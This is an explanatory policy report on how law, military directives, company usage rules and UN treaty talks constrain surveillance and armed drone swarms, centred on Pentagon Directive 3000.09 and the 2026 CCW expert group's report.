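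Baltimore's flights contributed to about 200 cases, roughly 150 of which were still open when the police deleted most of the data. These counts don't show how many crimes the images solved. Finding that out would require comparing similar cases with and without the images. The city ended the programme after what the court called mixed results.

### Human-rights tests and the Baltimore ruling

Human-rights law permits some surveillance. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, allows states to interfere with private life if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as public safety. The surveillance must be necessary rather than just convenient, and proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the intrusion. Flying twenty drones for an hour around a station where an armed man has just disappeared might pass both tests, but flying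 them over the whole city every day in case a crime occurs would be much harder to justify.

In the United States, the Baltimore case concerned the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Earlier Supreme Court decisions had allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper but required a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's locations. A lower court rejected the comparison with phone records because the planes showed people only as dots and didn't fly at night. It relied instead on decisions that had allowed police to use pole cameras and take aerial photographs without a warrant.

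The appeals court disagreed by eight votes to seven. It held that looking at the data was a search, and that running the programme without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The judges compared the planes to an ankle monitor on every person in the city, since police could look back through at least 45 days of movements. The gaps made little difference, because people follow habits and analysts could resume tracking someone from home the next morning. The court cited a study of phone records from about 1.5 million people in which four random points were enough to identify 95 per cent of them.

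The ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and it concerned planes rather than drones. Its reasoning would probably cover a swarm that stored linked tracks of a whole city for weeks. It probably wouldn't cover drones that chased a robber for twenty minutes, because the court kept the distinction between brief and prolonged tracking. A swarm that photographed each street every ten minutes would fall between these cases. Software would have to link its pictures into tracks, and would make errors, whereas phone records already connect each location to one phone.

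### The EU AI Act

The AI Act limits *real-time remote biometric identification*, which includes matching the faces of people in a public place against a database as they walk past. Police may use it only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
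- to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. A judge or an independent authority must authorise the use beforehand and limit the time, the area and the people covered. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything. No decision with an adverse legal effect may be based solely on a match. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, as its law database EUR-Lex shows, but the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* still lists the restriction on live identification.

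The AI Act's restriction on real-time biometric identification doesn't cover several kinds of swarm surveillance. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats searches of earlier recordings separately, so police could film a march on Saturday and search the footage for faces on Monday under different rules. The restriction also wouldn't have applied to Baltimore's planes, because their footage showed people as one-pixel dots, with no faces to match. Other laws, such as data protection laws, can still apply in both cases.

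The Act's largest exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A recital reproduced by the German firm DATUREX extends this exclusion to civilian and police systems when they are used for those purposes. But another Verfassungsblog article points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which remains within the Act. If a government flew a swarm over a demonstration it feared might turn violent, the Act's limits could apply or not depending on whether it labelled the flight public security or national security.

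Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that rights groups have also criticised the police exceptions. Member states are free to set stricter rules. The limits remain largely untested in practice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced enforcement action about a year after the prohibitions took effect in February 2025.

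### Safeguards that could work for a swarm

Longo recommends building limits on a system's purpose into its data architecture and access rights. He also supports "hard stops" that prevent a casualty-assessment system from quietly becoming a surveillance or targeting system. For example, a rescue swarm could have no face-matching software and no connection to police databases. Baltimore's limits were weaker because only the contract restricted the planes to daylight and one pixel per person, and the equipment was capable of more.

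*Retention* limits failed there as well. The police had promised to delete unanalysed images after 45 days. The Policing Project's audit, which the court described but didn't rely on, found that the contractor kept everything indefinitely for the first three months. After that, if police requested footage from a particular day, it kept that whole day's images, and they made requests on most days. After the flights ended, the contractor cut the archive to 14.2 per cent by keeping only images close in time and place to the tracks used in cases. It could have applied that rule from the start and deleted the rest automatically. A swarm's software would also have to delete copies stored on individual drones.

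Rules on *access* would require a named officer to give a reason for each search of the data, and the system would have to record what was on the screen. Longo would also give the people being watched a way to challenge how a system classifies them. They can do this only if they know they have been classified, so police would have to notify people they had wrongly stopped, at least when doing so could no longer damage an investigation.

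The AI Act's independent authorisation is a good model for other kinds of aerial tracking, but a permit for a swarm needs more detail. A permit that names only a district and a week would allow either one drone passing every 208 minutes or twenty passing every 10 minutes. The permit should also specify the number of drones, their sensors and the databases that police may connect to them. Judges would also need figures from previous flights, including how many alerts were wrong and how many people the police stopped because of them. A judge who knew that 100 of the last 109 alerts were false might still approve a search for a kidnapped child but refuse one for a suspected car thief.

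## Ethical guidelines for developers and armed forces

Designers, testers and buyers determine most of what a swarm can do long before it takes off. Armed forces, alliances and companies have written guidelines for them. The main guidelines cover AI or weapons in general rather than swarms, which causes problems when a swarm's task changes.

Suppose an army buys ten unarmed drones that search together for vehicles and report them. After a year, a unit fits small warheads to four of the drones. A software update then lets the swarm send an armed drone at any vehicle that two drones have identified as a rocket launcher, unless an operator stops the attack within 15 seconds. Weeks later, the swarm hits a truck loaded with irrigation pipes and kills the driver.

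### Binding rules and pledges

The most detailed guideline is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the Pentagon and the US armed forces and assigns duties to specific offices, but it is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban any of them. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

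Britain has broader rules. Its defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also opposed weapons that work without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement. Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) turned the principles into instructions for the ministry's staff. Because the publication covers military AI generally, it would apply to the ten drones from the day the army bought them.

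The international documents are pledges, and no outside inspector checks whether governments keep them. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which isn't legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague that same year. About 60 governments endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

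| Stage | US Directive 3000.09 | British policy and JSP 936 | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | People can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Teams assess ethical risks and effects on people | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses |
| Testing | Realistic trials, including a search for unexpected group behaviour | Evidence that the system is reliable and secure | Tests within the stated uses, throughout the system's life |
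| Approval | Three senior officials, twice, with exemptions | Closer scrutiny for higher ethical risk | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses |
| Training | The armed services certify operators | Staff understand the system well enough for their role | Staff learn the system's limits and the danger of automation bias |
| Use | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks | Human involvement suited to the context | People can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves |
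| After harm | Monitoring and correction, but no procedure for an inquiry | A person remains responsible | No procedure for an inquiry |

The documents agree on much, partly because the NATO principles and the Political Declaration closely resemble the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. They give the most guidance on design and testing, and the least on what should happen after a death like the truck driver's.

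### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central phrase sets no fixed level of human judgement. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that what is "appropriate" can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement in this sense can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without approving an attack. A commander who chose the search area, the hour and the type of target might therefore satisfy the directive even though nobody approved the attack on the pipe truck.

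Pentagon officials describe the directive as much stricter than it is. One told the news site NOTUS that it maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such statement. It defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, then explains how officials may approve them. The official may have been right about what the armed forces do today, but if so, operators are in the loop because commanders keep them there, and commanders could stop without breaking the directive.

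Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get new instructions from the operator. Its controls must be clear to a trained operator, show the system's status and include a clear way to switch functions off.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify what a swarm must do when it loses its communications link. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits this rule, although it would classify a weapon intended to select its own targets as autonomous and usually require high-level approval. Once approved, a swarm could keep attacking without contact as long as it stayed within its set area and time limits. An army that wants its armed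 drones to hold fire during jamming has to write that rule itself.

The directive also leaves open whether 15 seconds is enough. It calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but gives no figure. The officials who approve a weapon for use must verify that the displays, training and tactics "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. They could base approval on how often operators stopped an attack on a planted false target within 15 seconds, but the directive doesn't require that test, so they could also base it on a demonstration in which nothing went wrong.

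### How a reconnaissance swarm gets its weapons

The directive would not apply to the ten drones when they were bought, because it excludes unarmed platforms. The swarm's search patterns, recognition software and rule that two sightings count as confirmation could all be in place before anyone had to consider them as parts of a weapon. The Pentagon's general AI principles would still apply, but they require much less evidence.

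The directive applies to the swarm once it is fitted with warheads, and how much review it needs depends on who selects the targets. If the operator selects each vehicle and the software decides only which drone attacks and when, the swarm is *semi-autonomous* and doesn't need senior review. The same is true if the operator selects a specific group of targets, but the Department of Defense doesn't count a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, as a specific group. An order to attack any rocket launcher in the area covers a general class, so the updated swarm is an autonomous weapon.

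The unit therefore can't arm the swarm in this way on its own authority. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the plan. Before the swarm enters operational use, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review covers the design, the risk to people who aren't targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. The second requires test results and a completed legal review. Commanders in the field must make sure that nobody modifies a weapon beyond what the directive allows without approval.

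This would be a serious obstacle for the unit in the example, and it is the directive's strongest safeguard against swarms that acquire weapons gradually. But the unit could easily avoid it by having the update make the screen show each vehicle and wait for the operator to press "yes". The swarm would then probably count as semi-autonomous, because the operator would formally select every target, even though, by the earlier calculation, the operator might have six seconds for each. The three senior officials would never see the proposal, although the directive's testing rules and general requirement of human judgement would still apply.

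Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against incoming objects are also exempt from senior review, and the case for fast automatic defence is strong there. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver. Trials and exercises do not count as operational use, so an army can experiment with an armed swarm before the second review.

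The Pentagon has recently shortened other checks for counter-drone weapons. A memorandum that defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It forbids a service to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should also consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. This is sensible for a base under attack, and the memorandum doesn't change the rules on how forces use these weapons. If the same approach were applied to an attacking swarm, it would depend heavily on reviewers recognising a new warhead, or a new way of sharing sightings, as a material change.

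### Treating a group as one machine

The directive doesn't mention swarms. Its closest provision is a testing rule that requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". This calls for evidence of how the group behaves, but the directive doesn't specify what the analysis should contain or which result would be bad enough to stop a project. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

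The directive also requires extra tests for every new or revised *operating state*, meaning a condition the system can be in. Each unarmed drone in the example might be searching, following or returning, and each armed drone might also be attacking. A tester could cover these four states in an afternoon, but the states of six unarmed and four armed drones can combine in 186,624 ways (3⁶ × 4⁴). The directive encourages simulation, which helps, but it doesn't specify whether the "system" under test is the drone or the swarm. If testers choose the drone, every drone could pass and two of them could still confirm each other's mistake about the pipes.

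CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, makes the related argument that people still apply the directive to the drone or munition, when the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and commands many drones may be what selects and engages targets. It proposes to define an autonomous weapon as any "agent", in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In the example, the software update matters at least as much as the four warheads, and a reviewer who inspected only an armed drone would miss it.

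The CSIS proposal goes too far in covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include the map on which the unarmed drones mark vehicles. If so, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to review a great deal of ordinary software. A narrower rule would cover the command software and the drones together once the software can assign an armed drone to a target. The existing text may already allow this, since the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment needed to use them.

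CSIS is less reliable on how urgent the matter is. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U comes nearest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Only the first claim fits the public record on the V2U.

Treating the swarm as a single system creates a different problem, because its parts change. The directive requires a new senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. It doesn't list the number of drones, the mix of sensors or the quality of the radio links. A swarm could grow from ten drones to fifty with the same software and targets, and its owners could argue that nothing on the list had changed.

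The directive also calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly to correct unintended behaviour. In a swarm, a correction has to reach every drone. If an update teaches eight drones to recognise irrigation pipes but doesn't reach the other two, those two can still confirm each other's false sighting. Requiring all the drones to run the same approved software version before any attack starts would prevent this, but the directive does not require it.

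### Proposals from researchers

The AERoS procedure is more specific about groups, setting numerical limits on what a swarm may do when some of its members fail. These limits could supply the detail missing from the Pentagon's "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". For the armed swarm, a developer might have to show that one drone's false sighting leads to an attack in fewer than an agreed number of trials, both when every link works and when a third of messages are lost. The advantage of AERoS is that it sets a test a swarm can fail, but nobody has yet shown that it works for weapons.

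*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, Van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats control as a property of the whole team over time, including decisions made well before a mission. It suggests that designers draw *team design patterns*, simple pictures of who does what at each stage, and compare them before building anything.

In the example, two such pictures, one from before the software update and one from after, would have shown how the operator's job changed. Before the update, the swarm reported a vehicle and waited while the operator studied the images and decided whom to tell. Afterwards, the swarm acted and the operator had 15 seconds to object. Someone who looked only at the equipment might not notice the change, because the operator kept the same title and chair, and perhaps nearly the same screen. The method is far from proven for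 armed swarms, since the team's case study concerned soldiers and robots on a search and rescue task.

Drawing the pictures also takes little time or equipment, so an army is more likely to repeat the check whenever a swarm's job changes. A full group test of every new version would provide better evidence, but it would need aircraft, a test range and several weeks.

### After the attack on the truck

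Besides the control station's record, investigators of the driver's death would need to know which drone first reported a launcher, whether the second drone checked the report with its own sensors, and which software version each was running. The directive helps a little by calling for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, and for monitoring after the weapon enters service. It doesn't require a shared record from which an investigator could reconstruct how the drones influenced one another, and it doesn't assign anyone to investigate a particular attack. Other Pentagon rules cover suspected violations of the law of war, but a mistake by a properly approved weapon may not count as a violation.

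The driver's family would learn very little from the approval process. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it "cannot comment" on the directive's review of any particular weapon. Congress learns more, because the law requires that it receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. People outside government usually can't find out whether a given swarm went through senior review, got a waiver or counted as exempt.

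The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has provided some independent evidence on whether Pentagon teams follow their guidelines. Its October 2026 review covered ten AI projects that identify targets, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. It assessed them against six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memorandum, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least first steps toward following them. But officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

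Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers came from officials who had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. The answer on monitoring is the most worrying for swarms, because the danger in the example appeared a year after purchase and only continued monitoring would have caught it.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a department instruction. The office that teaches them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

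### US policy changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official account of how US forces decide what to attack, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg, which obtained it, reported in June that a new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which people start actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is usually called a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. The chapter also states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the version of the story that NDTV carried.

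The doctrine is more cautious elsewhere. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", though it doesn't provide any. Its new chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon, but it matters for swarms because staff officers plan and train according to doctrine, and this one tells them to expect machines to act first.

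When Bloomberg asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The statement is about the present, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. It also doesn't specify which operational decisions count as "critical". For the armed swarm, the critical decision could be sending the drones to the district or attacking the truck.

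On 5 June the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who reviews the pipe-truck attack afterwards and blocks the next one has taken corrective action, and the definition doesn't require that anyone be able to act before the first strike. The paragraph that orders the update doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force.

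The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive, and the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. A revision may exist without the public knowing, as the targeting doctrine did for two months. By law, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but this notice doesn't make the change public.

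Congress may write part of the directive into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The draft doesn't define this judgement, so the law would be as flexible as the current policy. The reporting duty would probably have more effect, because someone outside the Pentagon would learn of a case like the truck driver's. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he expects armed forces to want reliable weapons. He still saw a chance for Congress to guarantee the human role in decisions on force.

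The Pentagon is reorganising the people who would apply these rules. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic systems for all the armed services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have a first working version by 1 October. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create the command and then notify Congress, but that the Senate must confirm the commander and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon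 Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not pass it.

The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, includes building unmanned systems rapidly and at low cost, but doesn't mention human judgement. The omission alone is little cause for concern, because the directive would bind the new command too. The Senate's version of the plan is more concerning because it would give a similar command authority over operational testing. An organisation that exists to deliver swarms quickly would help decide whether they had passed. Keeping the Pentagon's separate test office in charge of the group trials would avoid this conflict of interest.

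### What AI companies allow

A developer can also limit a swarm through its software's terms of sale. In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks broke down in February, it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. According to NDTV, the company held that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons, an objection that better test results could answer. It also held that people should make the final decision to use force, an objection that applies however well the technology performs in tests.

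OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control of each attack, so this restriction is narrower than it seems. OpenAI says its contract refers to the policies in force at signing, so a later, looser directive wouldn't loosen the contract. But on this point the contract can't be stricter than those policies.

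A Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarms, with a $100 million prize, showed how a company can contribute to such a weapon and still keep to its own rules. Bloomberg reported in February that SpaceX and its AI company xAI were competing, and that OpenAI's models were part of other teams' entries, but only to turn a commander's words into instructions for the machines. It later reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, which the Pentagon didn't select. If one company's model turns "search the woods and hit any launcher" into tasks, another's recognises the launcher and a third's chooses the drone, each company can say that its product doesn't select and engage targets, even though the swarm does. Usage rules have the same weakness as the directive, since they cover one component and the attack results from several working together.

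The June memorandum limits how far companies can enforce their rules. It tells agencies to make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes is good for safety, because an unannounced update could alter what a swarm attacks after its review. But a company that found a dangerous fault in its recognition software would have to persuade the Pentagon to switch it off, because the company couldn't do so itself.

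The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is plausible after the dispute with Anthropic, although the text doesn't say that a usage rule alone is a reason to end a contract. CSIS sides with the government, arguing that the military should own its command software so that a chief executive can't take away a wartime capability. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and a refusal to sell is one of the few warnings the public sees.

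The memorandum forbids the national-security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". EPIC, a privacy group, calls such assurances "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The ban does add little to existing law, since it prohibits surveillance that was already illegal. What it permits depends on court rulings. Outside the five states that the Baltimore ruling covers, a swarm that recorded a whole city's movements might be lawful until a court ruled otherwise. A company's rule against mass surveillance would apply in all fifty states, but only while the government kept buying from that company.

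## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many armies at once, and it would be harder to change than a government's own directive or a company's usage rules, which last only as long as its contracts. States have mostly discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which they adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the convention's detailed rules are in separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

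The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a protocol that the other 127 want. This rule also gives the United States, Russia, China and India a reason to take part, because the other parties can't outvote them.

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group then spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years drafting rules without deciding whether they would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as delegations argued.

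### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

The ICRC and many states support a proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The restrictions, which the ICRC has proposed, would limit the targets, area and duration of use of all other autonomous weapons and require human supervision.

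For swarms, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would depend on how much unpredictability is too much, which lawyers already dispute under existing law. The ban on targeting people also has hard cases, though it seems simpler. When a team of Swarmer drones bombs a trench, the soldiers in it are the reason for the attack. But if the software searches for trenches, a government could claim that the target is an object. A treaty would have to specify whether the ban covers such attacks.

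The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires, which is close to the ICRC's first ban. It had no equivalent of the second ban; the nearest provision was that states "should" restrict the weapons to military objects, as one of several ways to ensure human control.

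### From the December draft to the September report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes the group's first agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system and affirms that the law of war needs human judgement and control. It also keeps restrictions on systems that can't comply with that law. But Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, calls the report "significantly watered down" and blames states including Russia and the United States.

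Several governments confirm that the text lost a lot of its content. Their statements are in two unofficial automatic transcripts: the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the day before the adoption, and the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from a preparatory meeting the following week. Austria complained there of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

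| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgement and control, exercised "directly or indirectly", according to Italy |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular the law of war | Only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
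| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't comply | The chair deleted the paragraph |
| Changes during a mission | The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Missing, according to France |
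| Modified weapons | States review changes that significantly affect targeting | Missing, according to France |

Human Rights Watch also says that the final text dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words was in the December draft, though all four were in a draft from November 2024. On 3 September Armenia welcomed "safeguards concerning reliability", so at least reliability had returned by then and was removed again within two days.

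In den Bosch told delegates that he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some of them objected that "shall" was treaty language, and using "should" instead might weaken duties that states already have. He left the paragraph for later negotiations.

The last two gaps in the table matter most for swarms. The agreed elements lack the rule on mission parameters, so they do not specifically prohibit a swarm from changing its own task in flight. They also lack the rule on modified weapons, so states have no shared text to consult if they disagree about whether fifty drones need a new review after ten have passed. The United States named the review of modified systems as a subject the group had run out of time for.

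### The American case against "human control"

The United States has long resisted any fixed standard of control. At the group's March 2026 session, it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States argues that the law of war already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It adds that a single threshold can't suit both a counter-drone gun and a loitering weapon in a city, and that fixed rules would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them.

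Austria answers the first argument by warning of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each government decides how much judgement the law requires, the same swarm may be lawful for one army but not for its ally.

The second argument is a sound objection to requiring a person to approve every shot, but the draft didn't require that. It called for "context-appropriate" control, which can vary with the weapon and the setting. The third argument is stronger, because a treaty does little to protect an army whose opponent hasn't signed it or doesn't comply.

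"Good faith" concerns what a commander honestly believes, while "control" concerns what the commander can do. A commander might sincerely think that a district is empty and send a swarm that nobody can recall. If families then drive in, the commander has still acted in good faith but has no control over the swarm. "Care" might cover some of this, if it includes choosing a swarm that someone can stop.

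The Lieber Institute article uses the war in Gaza to show how a flexible standard can fail. Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets, produced tens of thousands of names. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each one, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. This is a strong warning against flexible standards, but a treaty that treated any approval as "human control" wouldn't have helped either, because people authorised the strikes.

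In September the United States accepted the word "control" and praised the paragraphs that explain it. The American delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", which avoids applying the adjective "human", which the United States had rejected, to "control". Russia also calls human control important, but says that each state should decide its forms and methods. A government could combine Russia's position with Italy's phrase "directly or indirectly" to claim that drawing a search area is sufficient control.

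### Does the definition cover a swarm?

A definition of autonomous weapons that required one machine to identify, select and attack a target would exclude a swarm that divides these functions among its drones. For example, one drone might film a truck, a second match it to the target profile and a third carry the warhead.

The November 2024 draft described "an integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* objected that the phrase could imply one physical unit, when in practice the functions may be more dispersed. The December 2025 draft changed it to "a functionally integrated combination". Paragraph 25 of the final report refers instead to weapons and technological components "operating together". To count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, the combination must be "capable" of finding, choosing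 and attacking a target, with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The final wording covers the three drones because they operate together. It also applies to a swarm whose members swap roles in flight, since it doesn't matter which drone films and which strikes.

The new wording may cover too much. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains that the old phrase, "functionally integrated", left out equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, and "capable" broadens it further. A sensor might count as part of a weapon system, and need a legal review, only because its data could reach an autonomous weapon. Sari doubts the chair's statement that the new phrase means the same as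 the old one.

The broad wording is still better for swarms. An unarmed search drone that sends data to an armed one helps determine who is killed, so reviewers should test the two together. It is not always possible to know in advance which machines will work together, but a state could list the drones and data sources that may join an attack and bar all others.

An unarmed swarm alone falls outside the definition, which covers only combinations that include a weapon. If the swarm sends coordinates to a crew who choose whether to fire, it is supporting a human decision, and SIPRI noted that an earlier draft definition didn't cover such support systems either. If it sends them directly to an armed drone that attacks without human approval, the swarm and drone together fall under the definition.

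### Does approving a mission count as intervention?

An operator who orders ten drones to destroy any rocket launcher in a district has approved the mission without seeing a launcher. Under the December draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a person "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The Israeli Harpy, which Sari uses as an example, works this way. After people choose the kind of radar to attack, the Harpy flies to a set area, compares radar signals with a library of hostile ones, and selects and attacks a match without further confirmation.

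The June 2026 draft added an exclusion to the definition for systems where the people planning or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". This is reasonable for five tanks that an operator has marked on a screen. But "group of targets" could also describe every launcher in the district, which would exclude most swarms. In the debate on paragraph 25, Nigeria backed the chair's proposal to put "specific" before "group" as well, according to a UN transcript. That would distinguish the marked tanks from the unseen launchers, but states could still dispute whether the exclusion covers a known column of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive.

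The central sentence of paragraph 25 doesn't settle the matter by itself. It uses the word "intervention" without the December draft's words "in the execution of these tasks", so a government could argue that approving the mission is an intervention. The more natural reading is that approval doesn't count, because the sentence is about what the system can do without a person operating it. A swarm that finds and attacks launchers after one order can do all three tasks by itself.

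Read literally, "capable" also covers some swarms that wait for approval. If an operator must press "yes" before each attack but a commander can turn that setting off, the swarm is capable of attacking without the operator. This reading would close the loophole in the Pentagon's directive, under which a hurried approval may be enough to avoid senior review. It would also cover many systems that armies use with a person choosing each target, so those armies will probably argue for a narrower reading.

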